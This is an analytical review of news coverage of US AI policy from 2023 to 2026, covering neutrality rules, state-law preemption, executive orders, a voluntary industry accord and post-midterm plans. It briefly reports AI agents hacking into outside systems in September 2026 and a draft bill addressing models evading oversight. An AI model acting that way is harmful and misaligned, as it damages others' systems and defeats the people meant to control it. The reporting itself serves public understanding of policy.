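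The administration has a stronger case when it acts as a customer. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, accepted that the government may choose to buy only services that meet its criteria. But Walsh told Axios that it can't require developers to stop offering other users services that convey other ideas. A company could therefore sell agencies one version of its chatbot and everyone else another. The rule would do the most damage if companies found it cheaper or safer to change the version that everybody uses.

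OMB issued its guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks late, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The guidance relies mostly on paperwork. At a minimum, agencies must get a vendor's acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, instructions for users and a way for users to report bad answers. The guidance made the rule easier to follow, because companies can supply all of this without settling what neutrality means, but it left that question to agencies.

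The sharpest conflict between the government and an AI supplier was over military use of Anthropic's models. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting it. Two months later the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around that decision, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The July 24 story was right that federal contracts could draw AI companies into political fights, but this dispute was not about the neutrality rule, so it can't count as the "time bomb" going off.

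### How accurate was the story?

The July 24 story gives the plan's length as 23 pages, while Rubin and colleagues and Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) give 28. Both figures are correct, because the main text is 23 pages long and the cover, two introductory pages and two pages at the end bring the file to 28.

The story is less precise about the neutrality rule. It attributes the demand for "ideological neutrality" to both the plan and the order and applies it to any AI model an agency buys. The phrase comes from the order, and the rule covers only large language models. An agency buying software to spot tumours in scans, for example, would not ordinarily have to check whether it is ideologically neutral.

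On state laws, the story reports Trump's call for "a single federal standard, not 50 states" and adds that the plan did not directly address preemption. This is strictly correct, because the White House did not propose a federal law to override state ones, but it did propose using federal funding to similar effect. Page 3 of the plan directs the Office of Management and Budget to work with agencies so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary funds, and limit the funds if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. The same page directs the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work.

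The July 24 story left all of this out, although Axios had reported it the day before in *White House releases AI action plan* (2025), which quoted the funding passage and connected it to the failed moratorium on state AI laws. However, that earlier article incorrectly reported that a conflict between a state law and federal communications law could become grounds for denying funds. The plan recommends the funding review and the FCC's study separately and does not link them.

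The omission matters because the funding threat may be harder for states to deal with than an outright ban. CDT's Travis Hall told StateScoop that the moratorium was at least clear, whereas the plan created "an arbitrary standard" under which agencies could review and revoke almost any discretionary grant. The White House also said it would not interfere with "prudent" state laws but did not define the term.

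The story's other main claim is that most of the plan favoured speed over concerns such as model safety, environmental harm, concentrated wealth and job loss. The environmental part is well supported, since the White House rejected "radical climate dogma" and wanted faster permits for data centres under the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts. The part about jobs needs more qualification, because the plan proposed retraining workers displaced by AI and creating a research hub at the Labor Department to study the effects.

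The plan covers safety more than the story suggests. About six of its 30 policy headings deal with making AI systems safer or limiting the damage they could do. The White House acknowledged that experts often can't explain why a model produced a given output, and proposed a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on keeping AI systems under control. Other passages cover responses to AI failures and tests of whether leading models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

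Even some critics gave the White House credit for this. In *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (Stella, 2025), the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge condemned the plan as a handout to powerful companies but called its work on evaluation and interpretability important. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* found the plan encouraging compared with what many had feared, but warned that the research might get little money and amount to lip service.

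These passages still placed few duties on AI companies. Biden's order had compelled developers to report their test results, but under the plan the government would test leading models "in partnership with" the companies that make them. The firmest safety requirement applied to institutions with federal research money, which would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The White House wanted this requirement enforced instead of relying on voluntary promises. The story was therefore right that the industry had a green light, but it left out the research and testing the White House also wanted.

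## Coverage of Congress, state laws and new federal measures, 2023 to 2026

Congress began its own work on AI while Biden's staff were still drafting his executive order. On September 13, 2023, Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, held the first of nine closed meetings between senators and AI experts. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended. Schumer asked the guests whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and all of them raised their hands. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to senators hearing from technology executives in private.

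The show of hands didn't lead to a law. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues from both parties published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in non-military spending on AI and left most of the rule-writing to Senate committees. A year later, House Republicans were trying to stop states from regulating AI.

Maria Curi, Ashley Gold, Zachary Basu and Andrew Solender have bylines on Axios's coverage of that fight. Several other stories can be credited only to Axios. In a policy newsletter of May 27, 2025, Axios (2025) led with the proposed ban on state laws but mentioned Fried only for a scoop about Meta reorganizing its AI teams.

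### The moratorium

House Republicans had put the ban, known as the moratorium, into Trump's budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for 10 years. States could still have passed new ones, but Axios pointed out that doing so would have been fruitless. A Republican aide told Axios that the ban had a solid chance in the Senate because few senators had come out against it. The aide also thought it might survive the Byrd rule, which lets senators strike parts of a budget bill that have little to do with the budget.

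Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, championed a Senate version of the ban that would have required states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted certain federal grants. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal after a late compromise fell apart, but the aide had still badly misjudged the Senate.

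Trump's advisers were divided, according to Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails*. Many wanted light rules to keep the United States ahead of China, while others feared the ban would make it harder for states to protect children on social media. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, helped stir up opposition on the right. Advocates told Axios to expect another attempt at preemption, and one came within five months. One of these advocates, Eric Kashdan of the Campaign Legal Center, also hoped the ban's defeat would push Congress to write its own AI rules, but Congress has not done so.

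### One standard or fifty

The case for preemption is that companies sell the same model in every state, so conflicting state rules would force a developer to build different versions or follow the strictest rule everywhere. If developers follow the strictest rule, one large state sets policy for people who never voted for its legislators. Altman, who had asked Congress for regulation in 2023, told it in 2025 that operating under different rules in different states was onerous. Cruz and the Trump administration also argue that the burden would help China.

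Congress has accepted this kind of argument before. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed a century of such decisions in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. Carmakers resisted California's limits on exhaust fumes in the 1960s, then asked for a national standard once New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits. In 2016, Congress overrode Vermont's labelling law for genetically modified food less than a month after it took effect. Fu and Phillips-Robins found the argument strongest for AI model development, because it is a national industry with high fixed costs and the federal government is building expertise there that states would struggle to match.

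Opponents reply that the states acted because Congress did not. Axios noted in May 2025 that Congress had failed for years to pass even a basic privacy law. By then, 26 states had already enacted more than 75 AI measures that year. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes this case most often. He has allies in both parties, including Warren, the California state senator Scott Wiener, and the Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas.

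The opponents were right that the "50 standards" barely existed in 2025. Fu and Phillips-Robins cited a count of 107 AI laws passed by 41 states in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child abuse material or other sexual images made without consent, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it. A developer can obey all of these laws without redesigning a model. Only Colorado had put broad duties on developers. It enacted its law in 2024, not in February 2025 as Axios had written. Axios also described the law as a model for other states, but Fu and Phillips-Robins found that no other state had followed. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas heavily cut back another.

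The moratorium also offered no federal rule to replace the state laws it would have blocked, a weakness that a narrower law could avoid. Congress usually provides such a rule when it overrides state laws on a technology. Fu and Phillips-Robins noted that the Supreme Court has barred Congress from forbidding states to legislate in a field without also regulating the private companies in it. States would therefore have had an obvious argument in court against the House version.

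The case for a single rule on model development has grown stronger since they wrote. California, New York and Illinois now have different safety laws for the most advanced models, and Illinois was the first to require annual independent audits. The China argument has not held up as well. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of her party's main voices on AI in the House, calls it debunked. Trahan (2026) pointed out in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that California's law has been in force since January and that many of the world's top AI companies are still there. This is reasonable evidence that one modest law did no great harm, but not much evidence about the effect of many conflicting ones.

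### The second attempt

On November 21, 2025, Gold and Curi reported in the lead story of Axios' *AI+ Government* that House Republican leaders wanted to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Trump had a draft executive order against those laws, but Gold and Curi expected him to delay it. They called the effort in Congress a long shot. The leaders of both armed services committees were wary, and Trump's draft order also put states' internet grants at risk, which some Republicans had refused to do that summer.

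They were right about Congress, which left preemption out of the defence bill. Trahan later wrote that the White House had tried to insert "that same ban", meaning the 10-year moratorium. But Gold and Curi's reporting suggests the plan was less settled, with proposals ranging from limited preemption to a federal rule copied from California's new law.

Trump signed his order in December. A president can't cancel a state law, as Wiener had told Axios when the draft leaked, so the order directs officials to list state AI laws they consider "onerous" and refer them to a new task force at the Justice Department. Colorado's AI law is the only one the order names.

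The order covers laws that states have already passed, but it soon affected bills too. For Axios' *AI+ Government* of March 6, 2026, Gold interviewed people in Republican states where the White House had opposed AI safety bills. Melissa McKay, who works for a child safety group in Utah, said a mid-session White House memo had killed the bill there. Florida's House speaker, who said he shared the White House's view, refused to bring up a bill that DeSantis supported. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that week to object to the pressure. McKay is not a neutral source, since she wanted the Utah bill to pass, but her account fits the lawmakers' complaint.

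### The four-page framework

In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "fifty discordant ones", as quoted in Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states*. It also asked Congress to deal with AI copies of people's voices and faces, let developers experiment under relaxed rules, and write into law Trump's pledge to make technology companies pay for their extra electricity. The administration said that training on copyrighted work is legal but that the courts should decide the matter. It opposed letting states penalize developers when other people use their models to break the law.

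The four-page framework was not tied to any bill. In a "thought bubble" that can't be attributed to Fried, Axios judged that the White House was taking a position so it could later say it had tried. It also predicted, correctly so far, that Congress would find it incredibly hard to pass anything similar, even under Republican control. Dozens of House Democrats responded with a bill to repeal Trump's December order.

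Republicans also disagreed among themselves. A week later, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* compared two Republicans' reactions to a Los Angeles verdict that held Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive. Representative Kat Cammack of Florida played down the verdict, while Hawley called it hugely significant and wanted Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, nevertheless told Axios that the goal was to get a bill to Trump's desk in 2026.

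### The Trahan-Obernolte draft

On June 4, 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published the most detailed proposal, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They wanted comments before introducing a bill.

The safety duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that each would have to publish a plan for assessing and managing "catastrophic risk". The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plan would also have to cover theft of the model's weights and the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Semafor listed independent safety audits,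 incident reports and protection for whistleblowers among the other requirements. Companies would also have to report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs.

In return, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the national version. Roll Call noted that the text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

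Trahan and Obernolte came much closer than the moratorium's sponsors to the kind of preemption Congress has passed before, since they offered a federal rule, limited it to model development and set an end date. Carson still called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor under state laws into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the attention to catastrophic risk but thought the draft offered too little protection to justify overriding the states. Three years is a long time to wait if the federal rule turns out to be weak, because the technology changes quickly.

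In December, Trahan praised the California, New York and Illinois laws as protections that the moratorium would have prevented, though her own earlier draft would have displaced all three for three years. She could fairly answer that her draft, unlike the moratorium, would have replaced them with something.

Five days after the draft came out, Gold and Curi broke the news that the White House was negotiating its own preemption bill. Later that month, Axios' *AI oversight gap could leave a lasting legacy* said that Congress was on track to fail on AI as it had on earlier technologies.

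### Trump's order of June 2

Two days before Trahan and Obernolte published their draft, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) traced this change of direction partly to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had considered too dangerous to release to the public.

Trump had nearly signed a stronger version in May. That draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model, according to PPC Land, and investors and others in the industry, including Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, objected. Trump called off a signing event on May 21 and said he didn't want to hinder the American lead over China. He signed the weaker version without a ceremony, Fortune (2026) reported.

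*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and help pick "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access to strengthen their defences.

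Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before public release. News reports generally described them as a review before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer less. Because the test measures only cyber abilities, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory licence or approval before release.

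*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that officials went over the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4.

### The September accord

Pressure on Congress rose sharply in September 2026. AI agents had hacked into outside systems, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their own products could threaten human survival. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

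Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on a federal programme to test AI systems. Two House members wanted a "kill switch" that a human could use to shut down a system. Trahan and Obernolte were again promoting the FRONTIER Act, which they had introduced over the summer. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before it left for a six-week recess.

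In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) wrote that agreement on federal AI regulation was almost unimaginable that year, and probably until early 2029, whoever won the midterms. He saw Trump as the main obstacle, but also found Democrats split between those who wanted more oversight and those, like Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to ban superintelligence.

Johnson wanted to start with a meeting between Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies. Trump held one at the White House on September 29, which produced a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not.

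Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether they work, and have a committee of its board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also planned a board of about 10 people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

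Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms for Axios as telling companies to police themselves. Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they agreed to. An outside audit could still be useful if the auditor were free to publish its findings, but the accord as reported sends them to the company's board.

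Trump also signed an executive order that day, separate from the accord. In it, he told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" and asked Congress to put the new term into law. The order places no duties on AI companies. By December, Trahan was calling the government's main AI testing office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Both of Trump's 2026 measures are voluntary, like the 2023 commitments, whereas Biden's order required companies to report. Officials could still learn more from the June framework than they did from Biden's order, because participating companies hand over the model itself. The government gets less from the accord because auditors report to the companies.

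### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Voters in 10 states also decided more than 40 local measures on data centres and, by Trahan's count, chose limits in all but one case. She reads the results as a mandate for AI rules. The data-centre votes are weaker evidence for that than she suggests, because voters can oppose noise or higher electricity bills without having a view on safety audits.

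Democrats' many AI plans include protecting households from data centres' energy costs, requiring independent tests of advanced models and settling when a company is liable for what its AI does, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report republished by AsiaOne. Schumer, whom colleagues expect to lead the Senate again, put energy costs among his priorities. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to go well beyond its June draft. Independent evaluators would work inside the largest AI companies, developers would have to report near misses, and the government could order a company that failed to control a catastrophic risk to pause a model.

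As of early December, Congress has passed neither these measures nor preemption. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected stiff opposition from the administration. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. But Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a law was much more likely than people think, because a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. He said Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, as House Republicans tried to do with preemption in November 2025.
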